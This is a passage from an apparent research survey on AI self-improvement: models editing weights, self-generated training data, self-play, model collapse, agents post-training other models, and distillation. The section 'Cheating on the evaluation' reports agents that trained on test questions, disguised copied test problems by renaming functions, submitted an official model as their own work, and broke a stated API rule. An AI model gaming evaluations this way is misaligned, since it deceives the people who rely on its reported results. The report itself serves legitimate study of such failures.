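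Reading weights without tools works, but it is shallow. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of four game-playing networks three times each, and it named the game every time. When they shuffled the weights, it did no better than chance. But each input to these networks stands for one kind of object at one place on the board, so the first layer is close to a map of the game. With networks for three new games, GPT-6 Astra recovered the layout but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it missed the rule that the player hits a mole by standing still.

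Smaller models read weights less reliably. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reports that the model correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from weights. Over many more runs, Goworek and colleagues found that the same model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) when the weights were shuffled.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) replaced most of GPT-6 Astra's search with a conventional algorithm. According to GPT-6 Astra's logs, it took 15 minutes to find u, the direction associated with looping. It then spent about eight hours deciding which columns of the output matrices to change, and by how much. Removing u from every column in layers 15 and 19 raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Reversing u strongly in just 64 columns per layer raised accuracy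 to 55%.

Barry noticed that this long second stage has a standard mathematical form. Like other rank-one edits, GPT-6 Astra's adds a multiple of u to the hidden state. At token t the addition is (v·hₜ)u, where hₜ is the list of activations that the matrix multiplies and v holds one number for each column. A good v pushes the model away from u when it is looping and does almost nothing otherwise:

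minimise Σⱼ |vⱼ|

subject to v·hₜ ≤ −δ for every looping token, and |v·hₜ| ≤ ε for every productive token

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance. All the constraints are linear in v, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Minimising the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the solution also selects the columns.

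Suppose there are only two columns, the activations are (2, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1) at a productive one, δ is 1 and ε is 0.1. The optimal solution is then v = (−0.5, 0), which gives a push of −1 at the looping token and 0 at the productive one. Using v = (0, −1) would push just as hard at the looping token, but would disturb the productive one equally.

In practice no v meets every constraint, so Barry allowed violations but penalized them. To get a small edit, he kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer and solved again with the others fixed at zero. Each solution took about a minute. He tried the program with GPT-6 Astra's direction and with one he computed without a language model. For the second, he used a simple repetition detector to label tokens as looping or productive, then took the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups.

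| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Changed weights | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, GPT-6 Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, computed direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

Both versions used the layers that GPT-6 Astra had chosen, so Barry automated the search only after a language model had narrowed it down. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, started without that help. Syed had Qwen3.5-0.8B solve practice problems with thinking turned off, kept its correct answers, and used gradients to find the weights that mattered most for reproducing them in thinking mode. Training 140 of these weights raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Training runs took two to nine minutes on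 one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough in a run with 1,398 weights. Under the original limit of 32,768 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's edit reached 52.1%, while the best of Syed's edits reached 46.7% on its own.

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) covers a wider range of repairs with four formulas that use activations but no gradients. One caps extreme weights, another removes or adds a direction, and a third rescales activations that have drifted. The fourth computes W + RXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where X holds the activations going into a layer, R holds the desired changes to its output, and λ limits the size of the edit. On the loop-repair tasks in WeightBench, Yao's method scored 0.373, compared with 0.284 for Claude Opus 5.5.

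Language models keep an advantage in open-ended tasks that require working out what the weights should compute, such as writing a controller from a description. They can also call the formulas as tools. On 15 editing tasks, Kimi-K3.1 scored 10.33 out of 100 with scripts it wrote from scratch and 65.66 with Yao's formulas. It was evidently better at planning the edits than at calculating them.

### Stopping the loops without white-box access

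None of these alternatives shows that black-box access is enough. The linear program needs activations, Syed's method needs gradients, and both write to the weights at the end.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a program adds to a model's activations while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Syed found that one of his edits amounted to almost exactly this. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms, which are weights that add a constant to a layer's output, but certain activations in its first three layers hardly vary. If activation c stays close to μ, changing column c of the next matrix by Δ adds nearly the same vector, μΔ, at every token. When Syed added three such vectors to the unedited model, it solved 45.8% of 96 test problems, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the unedited model without them. Barry also concludes that a steering vector does the same job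 as his edit. Writing to the weights is therefore unnecessary, but someone still has to change the activations inside the running model.

Conversely, an editor can write weights without reading them. Ling and colleagues tested this with a sampler that chose edits at random and kept those that improved scores on practice problems. Its best model reached 32.8% on GSM8K, compared with 31.9% when Qwen3.5-0.8B chose its own edits from the same randomly ordered list of tensors. On MATH-500, the sampler found no improvement with the same number of edits as self-editing, which reached 17.3%. With about 70% more edits, the sampler reached 13.6%. Ling and colleagues did not run the sampler with the ordered list that gave the best self-edits, so the comparison covers only the weaker version of their self-editing method.

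A true black-box test allows neither reading nor editing the weights. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the original post lacked such a test, because it did not compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as different sampling settings. He also noted that GPT-6 Astra had only one run at each budget and that its results were uneven. Its edit scored 49.0% on IFEval with ten requests to run the model, but 39.9% with 25.

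In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) made the missing comparison by keeping Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights fixed and changing only how it produced its answers.

| Change | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 13.7% | 30,900 |
| Prompt asking it not to repeat itself | 7.9% | 13.6% | 30,800 |
| Temperature raised from 0.6 to 1.0 | 17.6% | 33.2% | 29,600 |
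| Repetition penalty | 22.8% | 43.1% | 27,000 |
| Thinking cut off after 8,192 tokens | 33.4% | 53.7% | 10,900 |
| Higher score for the marker that ends thinking | 39.6% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| Thinking turned off | 48.6% | 58.1% | 8,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra's edit | 51.7% | 67.6% | 21,900 |

None of these changes requires seeing the model's weights or activations. A user could make most of them through the model's ordinary interface, if it exposes the settings, though cutting off the thinking also requires a way to continue from a partial answer. Turning thinking off recovers 93% of the edit's gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K. The edit's remaining lead on MATH-500 is 3.1 points, which is smaller than the 3.6-point difference between Yang and colleagues' measurement of the edit and the original measurement.

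Raising the token limit from 32,768 to 81,920 made almost no difference. Only one of the 454 answers that had run out of tokens finished, and accuracy went from 9.4% to 9.6%. Asking the model each question four times with thinking off and taking the most common answer worked better. This scored 56.1% on MATH-500, 4.4 points above the edit, and used no more tokens. On GSM8K the two methods tied.

The edit still clearly outperformed black-box methods on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Turning thinking off recovered only 56% of the edit's gain on these questions, and voting scored at least 5.5 points below the edit. Overall, black-box methods replace most of this edit's benefit, but on some problems the edit still adds a useful gain.

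Claude Opus 5.5's repair of the same model is even closer to a change of settings. With 50 requests, its edit raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's. *Same Fix, Different Weights* reports that Claude changed only 6,144 weights, all next to the output. Claude multiplied the final normalisation layer by 0.68, lowered the scores of four variants of "Wait", and raised the score of the marker that ends thinking.

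Multiplying that layer by s multiplies every token's score z by s. The sampling software subtracts a presence penalty p from the scores of tokens that have already appeared, then divides all scores by the temperature T. Since (sz − p)/T = (z − p/s)/(T/s), the change has the same effect as dividing both settings by s. With s = 0.68, this is equivalent to raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.88 and the penalty from 1.5 to 2.21. This part of the edit alone gave 20.9% on MATH-500, and it accounts for nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Users could closely imitate the rest of the edit through an interface that lets them adjust the scores of individual tokens.

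A presence penalty may also help a different model. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a model that gets stuck repeating itself after pruning removed most of its experts, the subnetworks that divide up its work. A penalty of 1.5 raised the number of development problems the pruned model solved from 71 to 86. On a separate test, the gain was 4.8 percentage points, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.1, so it could be due to chance. The penalty had to cover the last 20,480 tokens to work well because many repeated blocks are longer than the 64 tokens the software checks by default.

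Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-0.8B in detail and Qwen3.5-2B more briefly, so their results do not settle how much of the 6.6-point gain that Qwen3.5-27B made by editing itself a change of settings would have produced. The rules of the 27B experiment blocked the simplest imitation of a temperature change, but the gain again came with fewer unfinished answers, so the same comparison is worth making.

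### Whether a model has an advantage on itself

A model that edits itself reads its weights with the same kinds of tools an outside editor uses. It can have a special advantage only if it also has information about itself that the tools don't show.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether models notice changes to their own activations. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the most favourable layer and injection strength. This is evidence that the model has some access to its internal states, but that the access is unreliable.

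The two conflicting studies of self-prediction used different tasks. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage in 2025 when they tested grammar. A model's judgements of which sentences were acceptable predicted its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they predicted a very similar model's. None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell which of its weights cause a fault, which an editor would need to know.

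Editing experiments show no sign of such an advantage either. Ling and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra's edits alongside those that Qwen3.5-0.8B made to itself. The best self-edited models scored 62.2% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH-500, while GPT-6 Astra's best edit scored 66.9% and 49.5%. The self-edited models' scores are also the best of many runs, and in runs that Ling and colleagues picked in advance, self-editing raised scores by an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

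The small model showed little understanding of what it was doing. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor. When the tensors were listed in layer order, 62% of its valid edits were to the first layer. For the edit behind one of its best results, the model wrote that it was undoing a multiplication by −1.9795, but it multiplied by that number again. Its explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice problem.

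GPT-6 Astra is far more capable and had better tools, so its lead does not show that self-knowledge is worthless. The control in which the editor kept its original weights is more informative, because after the first accepted edit the editor was no longer working on its own exact weights. On average, it did about as well as the editor that changed along with the model. A similar test for Qwen3.5-27B would compare its edits of itself with edits of the same weights by an outside model of similar ability.

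### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

Simple substitutes work so well on Qwen3.5-0.8B because the edits mostly remove an obstacle, the model's tendency to loop. Takehi and colleagues wrote in the original post that stopping the loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". An edit that adds an ability would let the model solve problems it could not solve before under any settings. Accuracy rises with either kind of edit, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart.

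Yang and colleagues designed a test that can. They took the always-looping problems, those on which the unedited model ran out of tokens in all four attempts, and gave that model 32 more attempts at each, four under each of eight changes to how it produces answers. They counted a problem as within its reach if any of these attempts solved it. On the 426 always-looping problems in MATH-500, the edited model gave 747 correct answers, 97.7% of them to problems within the unedited model's reach. On GSM8K the figure was 99.3%.

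The rest may not be new ability, because 32 attempts can miss a problem that the model solves only occasionally. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the edited model and the unedited model, with thinking off, 32 further attempts at the 101 MATH-500 problems that the earlier attempts had missed. The edited model solved 36 and the unedited one solved 55. On the 101 such problems in GSM8K, the edited model solved 41 and the unedited one solved 59. The unedited model still did better after Yang and colleagues accounted for its finishing more of its answers.

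The test was also applied to copies of the small model trained on correct solutions from Qwen3.5-9B, to check that it can detect a real addition. On GSM8K, these copies solved 13 more out-of-reach problems than the unedited model with thinking off. On MATH-500, they did not solve more, so the test could have missed an addition of that size there. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the test cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra's edit added the ability to solve up to eight of 185 questions. The edit probably added little or nothing, but only the GSM8K result is strong evidence of that.

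The failed attempts to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, fit the same explanation. On medical exam questions, where the unedited model gets about half its finished answers right, GPT-6 Astra's edit gained 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 from a higher temperature.

Syed combined GPT-6 Astra's edit with his own at half strength, and the model scored 62.2% on MATH-500, ten points higher than with GPT-6 Astra's edit alone. He suggests that GPT-6 Astra's edit improves how the model reasons and that his own makes it stop in time, but the extra points came from more answers finishing. The share that finished rose from 67.8% to 91.8%, while the accuracy of finished answers fell from 76.8% to 67.8%.

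Zhang and Li's result is harder to dismiss. They report that over five generations of self-editing, the share of test problems that Qwen3.8-27B solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, a net gain of 11 problems out of 500. But a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, so the original model might have solved some or all of the 11 with more attempts.

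Writing weights can add an ability to small networks. GPT-6 Astra's game-playing networks start with every weight at zero, so all their abilities come from the editor. Goworek and colleagues found that these networks behave like ordinary programs translated into weights. Two language models, working separately, turned one of the Breakout networks back into Python code, and both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The editor does much worse when it has no such program to translate. GPT-6 Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same design gives 96.7%.

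## Training on data and recipes the model chose

Training produced a far better digit recogniser than GPT-6 Astra did by setting weights by hand, because an optimiser can use examples to build a skill that nobody knows how to program. A model can use an optimiser on itself by choosing what it will train on.

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights. In the notation of *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), which describes an agent for this kind of work, one round of training is

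θ̃ₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ; Dₜ, hₜ)

Here Dₜ is the training data, hₜ the settings (such as the learning rate), U the training procedure, and θ̃ₜ₊₁ the candidate for the next model. Before training in full, the agent tries its data preparation on a few real samples and does a short training run to check that everything loads. It then tests the candidate on the same validation problems it used for the current model.

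Only the training procedure U reads and writes the weights θ, so the agent needs only a training interface. The gradient depends on the current weights, but the agent never has to see them.

Many of these systems train with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute. It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If B has 64 columns, BA is a sum of 64 rank-one edits. So training can make the same kind of change that GPT-6 Astra programmed, but with gradient descent choosing the numbers.

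### Self-edits in SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught a model to write good training data for itself. They call the system SEAL, and they call the text that specifies an update a self-edit. In one of their two tasks, the model has to absorb a passage so that it can later answer questions without seeing it. The loop works as follows:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads a passage C and writes a self-edit SE, which is a list of implications of the passage.
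2. A fine-tuning job trains a copy of the model on this list, which gives new weights θ′ = SFT(θ, SE).
3. The copy answers a set of questions τ about the passage from memory, and its accuracy determines the reward r.
4. After several self-edits for each passage, another fine-tuning job trains the original model on the self-edits that did best, so that it writes more like them.

The aim is to find weights θ that maximise the expected reward:

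J(θ) = E over (C, τ) of E over SE ~ θ(· | C) of r(SE, τ, θ)

The reward depends on the model's weights, θ, as well as on the self-edit, because the same text can help one model and do little for another. Ideally, the model would take its own weights into account when it writes a self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues point out that putting θ into the context is infeasible, so the model sees only the context C. The reward partly compensates by showing which self-edits worked on the current weights. Results from an earlier version of the model may no longer apply, so each round samples new self-edits from the current one.

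Learning about the weights this way takes a lot of compute. Each round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit. Those 750 training runs took about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B and tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

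| Training data | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Learning to write self-edits added 7.3 points in the single-passage test. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 was only 0.7 points, too small to be meaningful with 974 questions, but this still means a 7-billion-parameter model wrote training data for itself about as well as a much larger model did. SEAL rewards useful updates rather than right answers, so it trains part of g, defined earlier as the ability to produce improvements. Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after the second round.

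In the other task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose settings for training on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It could turn on ready-made ways of varying the examples, such as rotations and flips, and set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. After SEAL training, 29 of its 40 choices (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. A configuration designed by people succeeded every time, but Zweiger and colleagues used only puzzles known to be solvable with good settings, including the eight in the final test. The result shows that a model can learn to choose settings, though the sample was very small.

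*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL that used Qwen3-8B, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program. But both SEAL and the follow-up restrict self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed procedure uses to update the weights.

### From STaR to self-play

Training a model on its own selected outputs predates SEAL. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the next training run uses the attempts that reached the right answer. Self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues described in 2024, removed the need for known answers by having the model grade its own responses. Over two rounds, their 70-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The grader changes along with the model,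 but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that the judging prompt and the training recipe stay fixed.

Self-play systems also let the model set the problems. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model writes programming problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model earns a reward for writing problems that it can solve only some of the time. This training used no human-written problems and raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and programming by about ten points.

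R-Zero, also from 2025, replaces the interpreter with a vote. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, answers each one many times. The most common answer becomes the training label. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round, then to 48.4 and 49.1 in the next two. As the questions became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over the three rounds.

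A shortage of reliable feedback limits these systems more visibly than a lack of access to weights does. *MetaRSI / RSI2* includes a survey of 45 recent self-improvement systems, 69% of which work towards a target a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Zweiger and colleagues argue that methods in which the model rewards itself are limited by its current ability to judge, and they favour learning from external data.

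### When the updated model runs the next round

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* that this ability to judge can also improve. Their method, MASS, uses Qwen3.6-27B for every role in the loop, and the updated model fills them all in the next cycle. The tasks are long research-programming projects in finance, pharmacy and robotics.

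The model first writes a workflow, a prompt that tells copies of itself how to divide a task and what to report back. It carries out the task, compares the result with its best so far and revises the workflow. Once it has settled on a workflow, it runs the task 18 times, compares the results in pairs and keeps the 15 runs it ranks highest. Lee and colleagues then use LoRA to train the model on records of these runs. They delete the workflow from the prompt before training, so that the model learns to organise its work this way without instructions. The first cycle used 119 records from eight tasks, and training took about 19 hours on six H100s.

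The model learned the new habits. When given only the task, the original model handed work to a copy of itself in one of 110 runs. It did so in 48 runs after one cycle and in 87 after two.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as outside judges on three test tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred the once-trained model's work to the original's in 53.9% of judgements and the twice-trained model's in 69.9%. The once-trained model did better on a different set of five tasks, at 68.3%, but four of those tasks had supplied training data. Much of the gain from the first cycle evidently did not carry over to new tasks.

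Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The success rate on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, rose from 28.8% to 30.4% after the first cycle and 31.7% after the second. The score on MLR-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, rose from 1.58 to 2.40 over the two cycles. On DSBench, a data-science test, the score went from 0.473 to 0.465 and then 0.482, which is within the variation between runs. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, fell from 37.3% to 35.2%. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four research benchmarks. But on DSBench the score itself rose by only 2%, so most of the gain in score per token there came from shorter output.

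MASS provides better evidence of recursion than most such systems because Lee and colleagues also measured the model's ability to improve itself. To separate better planning from better execution, they had the original model carry out both its own workflows and those written by its once-trained successor. The successor's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. When the model acted as judge, its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. The training targeted neither skill, although the workflow comparison included the tasks that had supplied the training data.

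It is less clear that the improved planner and judge caused the larger gain in the second cycle. Showing this would require a parallel second cycle in which the original model wrote the workflows and chose the training runs. In a separate test with the task-solving model held fixed, a stronger workflow writer found good workflows much sooner. But for 11 of the 12 tasks, the original model also found a workflow that won unanimously within 20 attempts, so on most tasks using the weaker writer slowed the search without lowering the final quality.

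MetaRSI, the system behind *MetaRSI / RSI2*, includes the choice of what to change in its loop. One component turns the model's experience into checked training data, another edits the scaffold, and a third chooses a training recipe. A scheduler decides the order in which they run and can revise how each makes its proposals. The target model fills all these roles without help from a stronger model. Zhang and Li point out, however, that the recipes come from a bounded set and that a fixed optimiser makes every change to the weights. *MetaRSI / RSI2* also identifies a limit on self-generated data: amplifying what a model already does cannot give it an ability that never appears in its attempts.

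### Forgetting and collapse

Repeated training can also weaken abilities the model already had. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, updating the model after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though the model never broke down completely. The training didn't reward remembering, so a version that did might forget less.

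A second danger arises when a model learns mainly from text that earlier versions wrote. Suppose the model is just a normal distribution with variance σ². Draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat. Each fit has on average 1 − 1/n times the variance of the one before, so the expected variance after k rounds is

σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With 100 samples per round, only 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. The rarest outcomes disappear first, because a finite sample often contains none of them. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a similar loss in language models in 2024 and called it model collapse. When each generation trained on text generated by the previous one, the models first lost rare content and later produced nonsense.

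The effect depends heavily on whether each round's new data replace the old data or are added to them. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared the two approaches. In their linear-regression model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its level after the first round if the data accumulate. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models.

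Self-improvement systems also filter their data, which can add information if the filter is reliable. A vote among the model's own answers can become less accurate as the model changes, while a Python interpreter does not. In longer runs of R-Zero, scores eventually fell, sooner in smaller models. Lee and colleagues found that even one round can do harm. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B trained on 17 of its own single-agent runs won 44.0% of comparisons with the original, while a copy trained on 290 runs won 64.0%.

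### Agents that train other models

An agent can also practise choosing data and settings for a model other than itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of this skill. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets one of four base models with up to 4 billion parameters, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It gets no starter code or training data, and it may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation or submit a different model.

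In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It found a public dataset, removed test problems and began training on 203,178 examples. The run timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, which produced a model that solved 28.7% of the problems it tried. A final run made two passes over 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%, compared with zero before training. The process took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model usage. The agent relied on scores, error messages and a clock, all of which a training interface can provide.

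The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' official instruction-tuned models improve less over the base models. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, reports the most recent results.

| Model or agent | Overall | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BFCL (tool use) |
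|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 5.1% | 22.6% | 45.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% | 5.0% | 25.5% | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 7.5% | 30.1% | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 11.4% | 31.8% | 78.5% | 92.0% |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% | 29.2% | 36.2% | 87.0% | 85.0% |

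In March, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives a best score of 27.9%. By November, TrainExplorer had closed 72% of the gap. The November comparison leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the strongest agents may do better.

Part of this progress is easy to achieve. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and worked examples in the prompt close 24% of the gap without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions. The latest scores are higher, but the agents are still far behind on AIME.

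Agents have beaten the official models on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had the advantage of optimising for a single test, while Google was building a general assistant. However, the agent used only a tiny fraction of the computing power that Google did.

Better organisation accounts for much of the recent improvement. When both used GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 31.7%. TrainExplorer draws training methods from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one component per experiment, so that a change in the score can be traced to that component. In tests on the smallest base model, removing the library lowered the overall score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and dropping the one-change rule lowered it to 34.2%.

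AutoTrainess, another of these systems, gives the agent explicit procedures for preparing data, training and evaluating, and limits how it can carry them out. With GPT-5.4 it scored 26.9%, compared with 19.0% for the same model in OpenAI's standard coding agent, so a more restrictive interface evidently doesn't have to hold an agent back.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to train agents to do post-training. RSI-Dojo generates many practice tasks and collects records of agents working on them, which can then be used to teach a base model the skill. *TREX* (2026) introduces a benchmark of ten fine-tuning tasks taken from research and industry, each small enough for an agent to run many experiments.

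### Cheating on the evaluation

A loop that selects its own training data can improve its score by training on the test. Rank and colleagues used a language model to review the agents' code and data, and it flagged 23 cases across five agents in one group of runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March results, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own work.

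Some violations came late in a long session. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's API. Four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in its context by then.

If a reviewing model flags a run for cheating, PostTrainBench gives the run the base model's score, though the reviewing model can miss cases or raise false alarms. In a self-improvement loop, cheating could also affect later rounds, because a model that had memorised the test would choose the next round's data. Hiding the test problems from the agent removes the simplest way to cheat, and is possible whether or not the agent has access to weights.

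### Training compared with direct editing

The closest comparison between training and direct weight editing uses Qwen3.5-0.8B. Syed's method is essentially STaR with most of the model frozen, although choosing which weights to train requires more access than an ordinary training interface gives. His best edit scored about five points lower on MATH-500 than GPT-6 Astra's direct edit, but each of his training runs took minutes, while GPT-6 Astra's search took 20 hours.

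The tests on larger models differ too much to rank the methods. Zhang and Li's direct edits added 1.45 points to Qwen3.8-27B's mathematics score over five generations, and MASS added 2.9 points to Qwen3.6-27B's ScienceAgentBench score over two cycles. The tests also differed in the compute used and the room for improvement.

PostTrainBench gives some indication of what agents do when they can either train a model or work on its weights directly. The agents had the target model's weights on disk and could run any code, so they could have inspected or edited them. Every agent nevertheless relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and only Claude models added reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence that reading weights has little value, because fine-tuning is the standard method in the public material these models learned from,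 and the runs took place before the weight-editing experiments of November 2026.

None of these studies directly compared the same agent, with training access, with and without the ability to inspect weights and activations. Rank and colleagues varied reasoning effort, model size, time and scaffold, and *TrainExplorer* reports the effects of removing the library and the one-change rule. A modest change to PostTrainBench would allow the comparison. One group of agents would send data and settings to a training service and get back scores and sample answers. The other group could also open the checkpoint and record activations. Both groups would have the same ten hours and the same graphics processor.

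Inspecting the model could plausibly replace some trial runs. SEAL needed 750 training runs per round to learn which texts suited its current weights. If an agent could predict this from the model's activations, it could test far fewer texts. Withholding the weights would then slow this kind of self-improvement, even though the model can train without reading them.

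## Distillation from a model's outputs

Distillation can pass a model's abilities to a successor with a new design, which can't reuse the old weights. A training job adjusts the weights of one model, the student, so that it reproduces the outputs of another, the teacher. The job only has to run the teacher, so no one needs to read or change the teacher's weights.

### Token probabilities and sampled text

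At each position t in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability qₜ(v), and the student gives it a probability pₜ(v). One way to train the student is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between the two distributions:

L_prob = Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log(qₜ(v) / pₜ(v))

The other way uses only the tokens yₜ that the teacher wrote:

L_text = −Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

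The first loss requires the teacher's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which in a Qwen3 model has 151,936 tokens. Distillation researchers often call this method "white-box", but it doesn't require access to the teacher's weights or activations. The second loss requires only the text the teacher generates. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced it in 2016, and *SODA* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose outside users see only text.

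Suppose the teacher gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the student gives each of them 1/3. With either loss, a training step changes the student's score for each token in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. If the target is the teacher's full distribution, these differences are +0.37 for A, −0.08 for B and −0.28 for C. If the target is a single sampled token and that token is A, the most likely case, they are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, so the step lowers the scores of B and C equally even though the teacher gives B five times the probability of C.

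Over many samples, the second kind of update averages out to the first, so text eventually provides the same information. But estimating C's probability at this position with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 samples. Long texts rarely repeat, so the student usually sees one token per position and has to generalise from similar passages.

The choice of training text can matter more than access to probabilities. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics, which raised its GSM8K score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then used this model as a teacher and tried to pass the gain to a student, a fresh copy of the original model. The student recovered 12% of the gain when trained on the teacher's scores for its top few tokens, 56% when trained on the teacher's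 full probability distribution, and 96% when trained on solutions the teacher had written. The scores and probabilities covered only the text of the prompts, whereas the solutions contained the reasoning that the student had to learn. The teacher and student started from the same weights, which probably made the transfer easier.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

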